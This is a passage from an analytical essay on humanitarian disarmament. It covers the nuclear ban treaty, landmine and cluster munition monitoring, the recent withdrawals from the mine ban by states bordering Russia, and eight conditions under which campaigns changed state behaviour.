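People may want to abolish nuclear weapons even if they would use them in a desperate war. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) found that about 65 percent of Americans surveyed supported eliminating nuclear arms through the treaty. An experiment then showed participants either the American government's arguments against the treaty or information about what other groups thought of it. Both increased opposition, but the government's arguments increased it more, particularly those about national security and damage to existing institutions.

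The messages had little effect on how people felt about nuclear arms themselves. Officials therefore only had to raise doubts about this particular treaty, which is much easier than persuading people that the bomb is good. An ICAN poll showing that most citizens want their country to sign may be accurate, but a minister can learn little from it about how voters would react once the defence ministry had replied.

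People elsewhere hold similarly mixed views. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026), based on a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, found broad support for both deterrence and disarmament. A person can consistently support both if they want every country to disarm but do not want their own to go first.

Describing the victims does seem to help moral appeals. War Prevention Initiative summarises two experiments in which vivid information about the effects of nuclear weapons reduced support for using them. General Groves, who had held back Szilard's petition, feared this effect after the war. *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, reports that he told senators radiation was a pleasant way to die, and concludes that he was right to worry about what Americans knew.

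But an effect measured just after someone reads a message may not last in a real political debate, so Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, gave people messages from both sides. Most of the arguments had small effects that the opposing message largely reversed. The legal and moral arguments had much less effect than a warning that American use of nuclear weapons would encourage others to use them against the United States or its allies. That warning kept its effect even after people heard the reply, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*.

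This suggests that American voters respond better when campaigners connect the norm to voters' own safety. The norm is still relevant, because a precedent matters only if other governments take notice of what has been acceptable so far. Survivors' testimony was probably more effective in Nayarit and Vienna than it would be in an American election, because most of the diplomats at those conferences represented countries that would gain nothing from a nuclear strike.

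### The nuclear-armed states' objections

On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join the treaty. They said it ignored the security problems that made deterrence necessary, and that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. The treaty's supporters answer that a policy can work for decades and still fail once. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the 2026 review conference, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep the weapons forever and never use them, by design or by accident. Neither side can prove its case from the record, because 81 years without nuclear war could be the result of reliable deterrence or luck.

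Critics also said the treaty would weaken the NPT by offering states an alternative with looser inspections. Its parties must keep whatever inspection agreements they already have, but the treaty missed an opportunity by not requiring all of them to accept the stricter inspections that many states have adopted since the 1990s. Supporters reply that the NPT itself obliges its members to negotiate disarmament, and that the nuclear powers have weakened it more by neglecting this duty. So far the supporters have the stronger case, since no country has left the NPT for the ban treaty.

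A further objection is that stigma works mainly in democracies. PAX can lobby the Dutch parliament, but no comparable group can lobby Russia's or China's. A campaign that succeeded only in the West could leave democracies weaker against nuclear-armed rivals. ICAN answers that its treaty binds everyone equally, and Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, has joined. But Kazakhstan gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons in the 1990s, and its membership puts little pressure on Moscow.

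Supporters say the treaty has changed what governments say in public. In June 2022 its parties condemned all nuclear threats, whoever made them. That November the leaders of the G20, whose members include six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The first statement may have influenced the second, but Russian threats over Ukraine had given China and India their own reasons to object.

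### The position in late 2026

The treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. Those 101 states are a majority of the world's countries, but fewer than the 122 that voted for the text in 2017. The conference ended on 4 December with a declaration that attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties also agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed the trust fund that might have paid for it.

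Outside the treaty, most developments have moved away from disarmament. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, far below the peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but the UN expects the total to grow. In March 2021, two months after the ban took effect, Britain dropped a plan to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads and raised the ceiling to 260. China's arsenal nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, to about 600. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving these forces without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

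The NPT review conference failed for the third time in a row on 22 May 2026, after disputes among a handful of states including Iran and the United States (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Negotiators had already removed or softened passages on no first use, a successor to New START and the expansion of arsenals, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The draft still referred to the ban treaty. According to IPS, it also mentioned the human and environmental effects of nuclear testing for the first time, a modest gain for the humanitarian campaign, though the document never took effect.

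Lithuania shows how a threatened state may now weigh the stigma against nuclear weapons. In 1992, as Soviet forces were leaving, it adopted a constitutional ban on weapons of mass destruction on its territory. Euronews' *Lithuania takes further step towards lifting nuclear weapons ban* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the country moved closer to lifting the ban on nuclear weapons, and that the Kremlin warned this risked raising tensions. Lithuania never joined the 2017 treaty, so lifting the ban would not breach it. To amend this part of the constitution, two-thirds of parliament must vote in favour twice, at least three months apart.

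## Monitoring, stigma and withdrawal after the treaties

Lithuania left two humanitarian treaties before it moved to allow nuclear weapons on its soil. It left the ban on cluster munitions in March 2025 and the ban on anti-personnel mines that December. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland left the mine ban the same winter. No country had left either treaty before. Until then, campaigners had mainly tried to check whether member governments were complying.

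### How campaigners monitor the treaties

Neither treaty has inspectors to check the yearly reports that members send the UN on their stockpiles, contaminated land and clearance progress. The landmine campaign set up Landmine Monitor in June 1998, before the mine ban took effect, to compare such reports with other evidence, and the same team began to cover cluster munitions ten years later. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls this project the "de facto monitoring regime" for both treaties, though it has no right to enter depots and does not send researchers into war zones.

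More than a dozen researchers, covering over 30 countries, contributed to the Monitor's 2025 edition. They send governments questionnaires and look for what the answers leave out. In India they searched a public procurement database and found a state company's tenders for mine components. In Myanmar they used reports from a local human rights group that talks to villagers. A committee of five member organisations and the Monitor's senior staff review the text, and governments can send corrections after publication.

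The casualty figures are minimums and can change substantially. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025. The final report in November listed 1,891. A rise from one year to the next may therefore partly reflect better records.

The Monitor is also the research arm of a campaign, and its donors include Norway, Austria and Canada, which sponsored the mine ban. The best evidence of its fairness is that it reports damaging facts about governments its donors support. In April 2025 Ukraine declared that it did not produce anti-personnel mines, but the Monitor published social media posts in which a Ukrainian group raised money to make 10,000 of them with 3D printers, for drones to drop. The Monitor also avoids asserting charges it cannot confirm. In The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties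 from cluster munitions* (2026), one of its researchers said it had been unable to verify allegations that Israel, the United States or both had used cluster munitions in Iran.

If the Monitor or another government accuses a member of breaking the mine ban, that member faces bad publicity and formal questions but no penalty. In July 2025 a mine injured three Thai soldiers on patrol near the Cambodian border, and Thailand accused Cambodia, also a member, of laying it recently. Thailand used a treaty procedure that lets one member question another through the UN Secretary-General. Cambodia, which had said publicly that the mines were old, replied in October. A British expert told Reuters that similar mines in photographs from the border had been in the ground for a few months at most. A year later the Monitor still had not confirmed who had used mines there, according to ABC News' *Global land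 mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

Publicity has not worked quickly on Greece either. It missed its deadline for destroying its stockpile in 2008 and still had mines in 2025.

### What changed after the bans

The cluster munition figures below come from Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026), which summarises the latest Cluster Munition Monitor.

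| Measure | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stockpiles that members have destroyed | Over 55 million mines, in 94 countries | 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, in 42 countries |
| Countries that make the weapon or reserve the right to | 12 in 2025; more than 50 had made it at some time | 18 |
| Governments that the 2026 reports name as users | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
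| People killed or injured in 2025 | At least 6,929, including victims of other explosive remnants | At least 1,063 |

The destruction of stockpiles is the clearest effect of the treaties, because they set deadlines for it and most members complied. Some of the weapons were old and due for disposal anyway. Finland's were harder to give up because it has a longer border with Russia than any other EU country, but it joined the mine ban in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. Stockpiles outside the mine ban also seem to have shrunk, from an estimated 160 million mines in 1999 to perhaps fewer than 50 million. But much of that drop comes from a lower figure for China. The Monitor once estimated that China had 110 million mines, and China later said it had fewer than 5 million.

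The trade in mines almost stopped in the mid-1990s, before the treaty existed, so the early export moratoria and the stigma campaigners had created deserve more credit than the treaty's text. Between 1999 and late 2024, the Monitor never conclusively documented a transfer of anti-personnel mines between states.

The reason governments laid fewer mines is less clear. In 2010 the Monitor could confirm new use by only one government, Myanmar's, but by then several of the wars in which mines had been heavily used were over. Angola signed the treaty in 1997 but kept laying mines during its civil war. The end of the war made compliance possible, and Angola ratified the treaty in 2002.

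Casualties also follow wars closely. The Monitor recorded about 25 a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. The yearly total then rose to more than 8,600 in 2016, with heavy losses in Afghanistan, Libya, Ukraine and Yemen. In 2025 there were 19 a day, and the total for the year was 650 higher than in 2024. Syria alone recorded 587 more casualties, as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government and found mines and shells left over from the war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 figure to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That is fair for Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay them, but it doesn't explain the rise. The withdrawals from the treaty can't explain it either, since the first of them took effect on 27 December 2025.

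Cluster munition casualties rose nearly 240 percent compared with 2024, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026), but for a different reason. Attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 casualties, and leftover bomblets caused the other 117. Ukraine had 927 of the casualties, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026).

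The Monitor has never confirmed that a member of the cluster munition treaty used, made or transferred the weapon after joining. That record is impressive, but the countries most likely to use cluster munitions mostly stayed out. Thailand is a better test because it belongs to the mine ban but not to the cluster munition treaty. During the 2025 border conflict, it used cluster munitions against Cambodia while accusing Cambodia of breaking the mine ban. Membership may well have made the difference, though mines are also of little use against distant targets.

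Mine clearance depends on both the treaty and donors' money. According to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), deminers cleared about 163 square kilometres of mined land in 2025, 95 percent of it in member states, and destroyed some 115,000 anti-personnel mines. The treaty gives members a deadline and a right to seek help, but donors decide who receives that help. In 2024 Ukraine received a third of all international funding, while Chad and Niger received little or none. The United States, the largest donor, froze its funding in 2025. Contributions to the UN's mine action trust fund had already been falling, from $125 million to $46 million in the seven years to 2025, according to YubaNet.

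In 2014 members set a goal of finishing clearance by 2025, but only five countries had done so since then. "2030 seems to be the new 2025," one of the Monitor's researchers told UN News (2025). A farmer in Chad is probably in more immediate danger from the loss of a clearance grant than from Finland's decision to leave the treaty.

### American reversals and Russian mines

The United States has never joined the mine ban, but its policy has moved towards the treaty and away from it several times. Bill Clinton promised to stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003. In 2004 George W. Bush dropped the goal of joining the treaty but agreed to give up mines that stay active indefinitely. Barack Obama ruled out use outside Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In December 2025 Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled Biden's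 policy. The Monitor took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 and removed it again in 2022.

American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed much more than American use of them. The armed forces have hardly used the mines since the 1991 Gulf War, with one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002. Stigma may have helped to restrain them, but they have also fought few wars in which they had to hold a front line against a large army.

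Ukraine had such a front line, and it asked for mines. On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send them, although its policy ruled out exports. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin explained that Russian assaults now began with soldiers on foot rather than armoured vehicles. The announcement came five days before the treaty's review conference in Cambodia, and at least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern. A second shipment followed in December. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the mines "essential", but Ukraine belonged to the treaty and breached it by accepting them.

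The United States had already sent Ukraine cluster munitions. ThePrint reports at least seven shipments between July 2023 and October 2024, some of which apparently passed through Germany, a member of the cluster munition treaty. The Pentagon promised to choose shells with a dud rate of no more than 2.35 percent. The field study in Lebanon had discredited this kind of assurance, and 2.35 percent was above the 1 percent limit that American law normally sets for exports. Neither Ukraine nor the United States had joined the treaty, so neither broke a treaty commitment through the transfer.

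The Monitor found no new shipments of cluster munitions to Ukraine under Trump as of September 2025, but the United States was buying the weapons again. That month Israel signed a three-year contract to produce them for the American military, five years after announcing that its last manufacturer had stopped making them. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress it planned to deliver almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

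There is little sign that stigma has restrained Russia. Since February 2022 its forces have used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine, and factory markings show that some of the mines were only a year old when the invasion began. One of the newest types, the POM-3, has a sensor that detects footsteps, and in 2015 its designers claimed it could tell soldiers from civilians. Russia used to abstain on the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the mine ban, but in 2024 it was the only country to vote against it.

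### Why five governments left the mine ban

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the cluster munition treaty. It was the first country to leave any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it. In March 2025 the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban treaty, and Finland announced on 1 April that it planned to leave too.

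The Baltic states gave notice on the same day in June 2025 and had left the treaty by the end of the year. Finland's withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

The four ministers argued that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". The treaty also bound their countries but not Russia. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry, which describes Russia's mass use of mines as creating "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". A small country would have to slow an invasion until its allies arrived, and minefields are a cheap way to do that.

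Finland decided to leave the treaty although its prime minister said that the country faced no immediate military threat. Under the treaty's notice rule, a government that might want mines in a war has to leave while it is still at peace.

The armies themselves had recently advised against leaving. Latvia's armed forces reviewed the treaty in January 2024 and recommended staying in it. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that other weapons were more effective, that anti-personnel mines did little against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields day and night would take too many people. The Estonian commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability.

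Three months after Merilo spoke, his defence minister recommended withdrawal. Nobody had published new evidence about mines in the meantime, but Trump had returned to office and briefly cut off aid to Ukraine. Doubts about American protection probably explain the timing better than anything learned about mines. Kalniņš's point about mechanised infantry had also weakened, if Austin was right that Russian attacks now began on foot.

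The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, replied in June 2025 that the consensus against mines was "starting to fracture", and she rejected the idea that any mine could be safe. Campaigners collected more than 80,000 signatures across Europe. Tun Channareth, the Cambodian survivor who had accepted the Nobel Prize in 1997, delivered an appeal from 21 prominent people, including Lloyd Axworthy. None of the five governments changed course. The campaigners' best argument was the armies' own advice, because it directly addressed the claim of military need. Appeals to the norm did not address how a country such as Latvia could stop Russian infantry.

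At least 22 member states expressed concern about the withdrawals, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines describes the overall public reaction as "relatively muted". Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions reacted even more mildly to Lithuania's departure from that treaty. A July 2026 working paper (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) lists the departure among several "growing challenges" and describes it as an exercise of national sovereignty.

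### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine could not leave the mine ban during its war with Russia, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. The explanatory note to its draft law relied on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that sometimes allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. When Ukraine signed the mine ban, Russia, Britain and the United States had already promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum not to use force against Ukraine. Russia's invasion had removed that protection.

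The Monitor's lawyers reply that the mine ban applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations, and prevents withdrawal from taking effect during a war. The drafters therefore foresaw that a member might be attacked and decided that the ban should still apply. The Monitor adds that the Vienna Convention's rule does not cover armed conflict. This argument is less decisive, because the article it cites only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects treaties. But the wording of the mine ban alone makes Ukraine's case very weak.

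Ukraine had other reasons to present its decision as a lawful suspension. It depends on European governments that support the treaty and on donors who pay for mine clearance. Its parliament wrote a legal justification, and its officials continued to deny that the country made mines. The norm made the government reluctant to acknowledge using mines, though it did not prevent their use.

### Do states keep such promises only while they are cheap?

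The withdrawals fit that suspicion well. Apart from Belarus, Russia's ally, seven members of the mine ban bordered Russia in early 2025. Five have left, Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, and only Norway remains. Norway hosted the negotiations in Oslo, and its border with Russia is short and remote, so staying is less risky for Norway than it would be for Estonia. Most of the 162 remaining members have no reason to expect an invasion, so their continued membership is weak evidence of what they would do if they expected one.

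Yet keeping the promise sometimes meant giving up military options. Finland gave up a working arsenal in peacetime, and Lebanon has recently joined despite its repeated wars with Israel. Lebanon has much mined land and may hope for more help with clearing it, but a government that cared only about its military options would have stayed out. The five states that left also followed the treaty's rules by giving notice and waiting six months, during which they still had to comply.

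Stigma made leaving the treaty only a little harder. No government imposed sanctions on the five countries. They had voted for the UN resolution supporting the mine ban as recently as December 2024, and Finland had joined its Nordic neighbours in October that year in urging every country to join the treaty, but neither act made it noticeably harder to leave a few months later.

Rebuilding the arsenals will cost them more. Poland has talked of laying up to a million mines along its borders with Russia and Belarus, and Finland and Lithuania plan to start production. If they had promised only not to use their mines, and not also to destroy them, they could have taken them out of storage the day the treaty stopped binding them.

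## The conditions under which moral authorities changed state behaviour

The five governments that left the mine ban had at least given up mines for a time. No nuclear-armed state has given up its nuclear weapons, even temporarily, in response to a campaign, although people have campaigned against them for far longer. Eight conditions explain much of why moral authorities changed state behaviour in some cases and not in others.

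### The eight conditions

Each condition needs a definition that people can apply regardless of their opinion of the campaign. Here, a "holder" is a state that has the weapon, is acquiring it or, for the test ban, is testing it.

- Visible harm: before governments decided, a newspaper could show people whom the weapon had hurt, and an untrained reader could understand what had happened to them.
- Definable object: negotiators could describe what they were banning without also banning something that armies meant to keep. A lawyer with the text and a weapon's specifications could usually say whether the rule covered it.
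- Low or replaceable military value: when they decided, the holders' armed forces could do without the weapon or had another way of doing the same job.
- Knowledgeable messenger with no stake: someone with expert or first-hand knowledge of the point in dispute supported the restriction and stood to gain no money, office or military advantage from it.
- Sponsor state: a government adopted the demand and convened or led the negotiation.
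- Forum without a veto: the participants could adopt a text even if holders objected or stayed away.
- Pressure inside a holder: in at least one holder, people on whom the government depended, such as voters, legislators or senior officers, demanded the change.
- Observable compliance: outsiders could detect a serious breach without the holder's cooperation.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, arrive at a partly similar list of conditions from a longer history that begins with ancient bans on poison. They argue that restraint depends on whether states want it and whether it is feasible. Whether states want it depends on the balance between a weapon's military value and its horribleness. Restraint is feasible when the rule is clear, states can comply with it and check on one another, and few enough states have to agree. Messengers, sponsors and voting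 rules matter much less in this scheme, because Scharre and Lamberth ask when states restrain themselves rather than how outsiders can bring this about.

They consider military value the most important factor, but it is the easiest to misuse. If a weapon counts as useless because governments gave it up, no case could ever count against the condition. A safer test is whether armies had a substitute at the time of the decision. Even then, the answer may depend partly on the campaign. Project Ploughshares notes that negotiating humanitarian restrictions can lower the value governments see in a weapon, and the ICRC studied landmines in 26 conflicts with that aim. A weapon's high value can also win supporters for a ban. In 1907 Britain backed renewing a ban on dropping bombs from the air, which it had refused to join in 1899, because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy.

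In the table, "partly" means that a condition held only weakly, or only for some of the states or weapons. The last row gives the highest level of influence each campaign helped to reach.

| Condition | Test ban, 1963 | Churches on deterrence | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
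| Definable object | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low or replaceable military value | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Knowledgeable messenger with no stake | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Sponsor state | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forum without a veto | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure inside a holder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
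| Observable compliance | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Highest level reached | Conduct | Declared position; conduct in the Netherlands | Conduct | Conduct | Conduct | Treaty text |

No campaign has clearly reached the fifth level, persistence under threat. The test ban and the laser protocol have lasted, but governments could still test underground and use every other kind of military laser, so neither rule has had to stop a government from doing something it thought essential. The mine ban did come under that pressure on Russia's borders, and most of its members there left.

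### The doubtful scores

Newspapers could show the Japanese fishermen whom the Bravo test had contaminated, but nobody could identify a particular child whom strontium-90 had made ill. Blinding lasers had hardly any known victims. The churches and the campaigners for a nuclear ban had the most terrible evidence, Hiroshima, yet they did not change what the major powers did. The campaigns against nuclear testing and blinding lasers did, so visible harm clearly cannot achieve much by itself.

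The kind of injury may matter as well. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that weapons have historically been difficult to ban if field hospitals can treat the wounds with their existing procedures. Landmines and blinding lasers, both banned by treaty, fit his finding, since mine blasts drive soil deep into the leg and a destroyed retina does not heal. But untreatable injuries don't always lead states to give up a weapon. No hospital can cope with a nuclear explosion, and several states still have nuclear weapons.

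Cluster munitions get a "yes" for definition because anyone can count and weigh the submunitions in a shell, although governments argued for more than a year before agreeing on those criteria. *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) reports that states agreed to ban landmines before they settled the definition, which was possible because everyone already knew roughly what a landmine was. Scharre and Lamberth point out that both treaties open with a promise never to use the weapon "under any circumstances" and leave the exceptions to the definitions. This preserved the stigma of a total ban but let some governments keep particular weapons. Among the churches, the Dutch council opposed 48 identifiable missiles, but the American bishops had a harder problem because they were judging an intention, which no treaty could define.

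A weapon's military value depended on the country. Germany and France could replace some of their cluster munitions more easily than Norway could, and Canada could do without mines more easily than Finland could.

A messenger also needs to know about the point officials dispute. Bishops and doctors could speak about the suffering nuclear weapons cause, but they had no special knowledge of whether deterrence prevented war. The weapons experts who studied the M85 bomblet in Lebanon were in a much stronger position, because the dispute was about how often it failed to explode.

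The test ban had no sponsor in the usual sense, because the United States and Britain were testing nuclear weapons themselves, and the limited ban they proposed was less than the campaigners wanted. American marchers could put pressure on Kennedy, but Khrushchev faced no comparable pressure at home, so domestic pressure cannot explain why he agreed to the ban.

The humanitarian treaties' weaknesses in observable compliance are common in arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent provide for no oversight at all. But a treaty can lack inspectors and still be easy to check. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty created no inspectorate, yet a foreign government with the right instruments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Mines and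 cluster munitions leave traces where armies use them, but outsiders cannot see into the depots that store them or into a workshop that builds laser weapons.

### Why some campaigns obtained only a text

The campaigns for treaties banning nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster munitions all had visible victims, a weapon that everyone could identify, willing sponsor states and a forum in which no state that held the weapon could block the result. These conditions were enough to produce a treaty, but not to change the behaviour of the states that held the weapons. Armies gave up mines and cluster munitions mainly where they had substitutes or expected little need for them, and where people at home wanted a ban.

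In the test ban and laser protocol negotiations, the major powers could have refused any text they disliked, but they changed their conduct anyway. They had other ways to test warheads and disable soldiers. Scientists and doctors had challenged their reasons for refusing, and legislators or voters were pressing them. The Dutch missile delay happened under similar conditions, since the country could still rely on its allies and the government depended on doubters in its own party.

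Low military value is probably not a strict requirement, though. Scharre and Lamberth offer chemical weapons as a counterexample. Even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot accurately. This would give an army an advantage, yet most states have refrained from using gas. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint to the suffering gas causes and to the fear that an enemy would reply in kind. States can fear retaliation without any campaign, but that fear restrains them only while both sides hold back, so it could not protect the mine ban once Russia was laying mines across Ukraine.

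### Two routes to restraint

Campaigners have used two routes to change state behaviour. On the majority route, most states adopt a ban without the major military powers and rely on stigma to restrain those powers later. On the persuasion route, the states that have the weapon come to accept the rule.

The majority route cannot begin without a sponsor and a forum where no state has a veto. Bennett interviewed 21 diplomats, negotiators and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties for *Evolution of Treaties* (2025). He found that campaigners very rarely initiate a treaty, and then only through a state. More often they give information to a government that is already considering a treaty, and convince it that one is needed and politically feasible. A sponsor had to organise the process that produced the cluster munition ban. According to Wan and colleagues, governments in that process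 committed to a goal before they started negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and let campaigners take part.

Visible harm matters on this route because states that do not own a weapon need a reason to spend time on banning it. A ban must also do some good without the major powers, as the mine ban did. The nuclear ban does much less direct good, so it depends almost entirely on stigma.

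Stigma has worked best where someone inside the state that held the weapon could use it. Scharre and Lamberth, like Petrova, credit the cluster munition ban with changing American policy from outside. But American policy on mines has reversed several times as presidents changed. Bennett finds that campaigners have much less influence over nuclear treaties than over humanitarian ones.

The persuasion route has much stricter conditions for the weapon and looser ones for the forum. The states that hold the weapon must be able to do without it, or at least without the part that the rule forbids. The ban must also be defined narrowly enough to show them what they can keep. An expert whom officials respect has to answer their objections, and people at home have to make refusal politically difficult. Public horror can be weaker. A veto may even help, because a military power is more willing to join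 talks where it can't be outvoted.

The more a state could gain by cheating, the more closely outsiders must be able to check compliance. A secret series of atmospheric nuclear tests could have given one superpower an advantage, so it mattered that the other could detect them. A hidden stock of blinding lasers would be unlikely to decide a war, and governments accepted a protocol without inspectors.

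Wan and colleagues argue that strict verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Bennett thinks that trust makes a treaty easier to negotiate but is not essential, because governments join when it serves their interests. The test ban supports Bennett's view. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war less than a year before it, but neither had to trust the other about explosions he could detect himself.

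States that hold a weapon have occasionally changed course without a treaty. In the late 1970s the United States planned to deploy neutron bombs in Europe, nuclear weapons that could kill people while leaving buildings largely undamaged. Scharre and Lamberth report that it halted the deployment after considerable public opposition. There was hardly any negotiating forum, but the United States already had many other nuclear weapons in Europe, so it gave up little by stopping.

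The two routes can also work together, as they did when Britain gave up its cluster munitions. The majority in Dublin set a deadline for Gordon Brown to decide, and critics at home gave him a reason to agree. Without a majority ready to proceed, he could have kept discussing dud rates in the CCW.

Each approach has a drawback. The landmine negotiators obtained a broad ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not join it. All three joined the protocol on blinding laser weapons, but its main prohibition does not protect soldiers who are looking through binoculars.

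### Which weapons get a campaign at all

All six campaigns had prominent backers, but efforts to restrict many other weapons never attract any. In *'Lost' Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter argues that a few well-connected organisations "vet" the agenda, and that an issue seldom becomes prominent until one of them adopts it, however hard others work on it.

Her main example is the campaign against autonomous weapons. Academics had been raising the subject since 2004. When Carpenter asked leading disarmament campaigners about it in 2009, many were bemused, and one told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." By the spring of 2011, no campaigning organisation had formally put the issue on its agenda. The president of the ICRC raised it in a speech late that year, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban in a report in 2012. Within a month, nine well-known organisations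 had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. The academics had been making much the same case for years, so the endorsements probably mattered more than any new argument.

Actual harm does not explain which weapons campaigners choose to oppose. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why they chose a weapon that did not yet exist over depleted uranium munitions, which critics say have damaged the health of thousands of people. In the abstract of an earlier article, reproduced in Duck of Minerva's *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*, she argues that campaigners have ignored at least as many comparable weapons as they have helped to ban.

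In focus groups reported in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), practitioners mentioned five kinds of influence on such choices: the person promoting the issue, the organisation that might adopt it, the political context, the issue itself and relations within the network of organisations. When they judged particular proposals, they referred most consistently to the issue and the network. An organisation might ask, for instance, whether a partner already works on the subject. This evidence is limited because practitioners may not know, or may not admit, why their organisation turned a proposal down. Carpenter does not claim that networks outweigh all the other influences.

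Her work complicates any explanation that starts from campaigns, because if leading organisations prefer issues they expect to win, their record exaggerates what campaigning can achieve. This preference may also explain why visible harm and a definable object appear so often in the table. Organisations may look for both before they commit, in which case weapons that lacked them never became cases.

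### How much campaigners can control

Horowitz and Macdonald, drawing on Carpenter, Price and others, give four reasons for the success of the landmine campaign: strong leadership of a broad coalition, publicity, an argument based on existing law, and access to governments at UN meetings. Access was a mixed benefit, because the UN meetings on the CCW gave campaigners an audience but also gave opponents of a ban a veto. A later campaign can copy the other three, but Horowitz and Macdonald doubted that this would be enough for autonomous weapons, because landmines also had a clear definition, visible casualties and low military value, which a campaign cannot copy.

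Campaigners naturally stress what they can control. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) urges them to keep cooperating, and credits this approach with making past achievements possible. This is a persuasive account of how the treaties came about, but the nuclear campaigners cooperated with friendly governments in much the same way, and no nuclear-armed state joined their treaty. Strategy still matters within the limits imposed by the nature of the weapon, and Rosert and Sauer, in *How not to stop the killer robots*, think that campaigners' choices have a major effect on the outcome.

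A campaign's success may also depend on when it takes place. Bosheim, Løvold and Marsh (2024), in *What Can We Learn from Past Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns?*, trace a series of later agreements to the success of the landmine campaign, but note growing concern that such campaigning is losing momentum. Their companion brief, *Navigating the Current Realities of Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns* (2024), describes organisations struggling to survive as funding shrinks, governments become more polarised and distrust of international institutions grows. They warn that earlier roadmaps may no longer work. If they are right, a campaign that met the same conditions today could achieve less than it would have in 1997. Sponsors have already proved unreliable, as when Norway stayed away from the nuclear ban talks.

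### What six cases cannot settle

Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, and the table has only six cases, so many other explanations would fit it equally well. The cases are also not independent. Campaigners against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons deliberately copied the landmine campaign, so it is unsurprising that all three campaigns looked for sponsor states and a forum without a veto.

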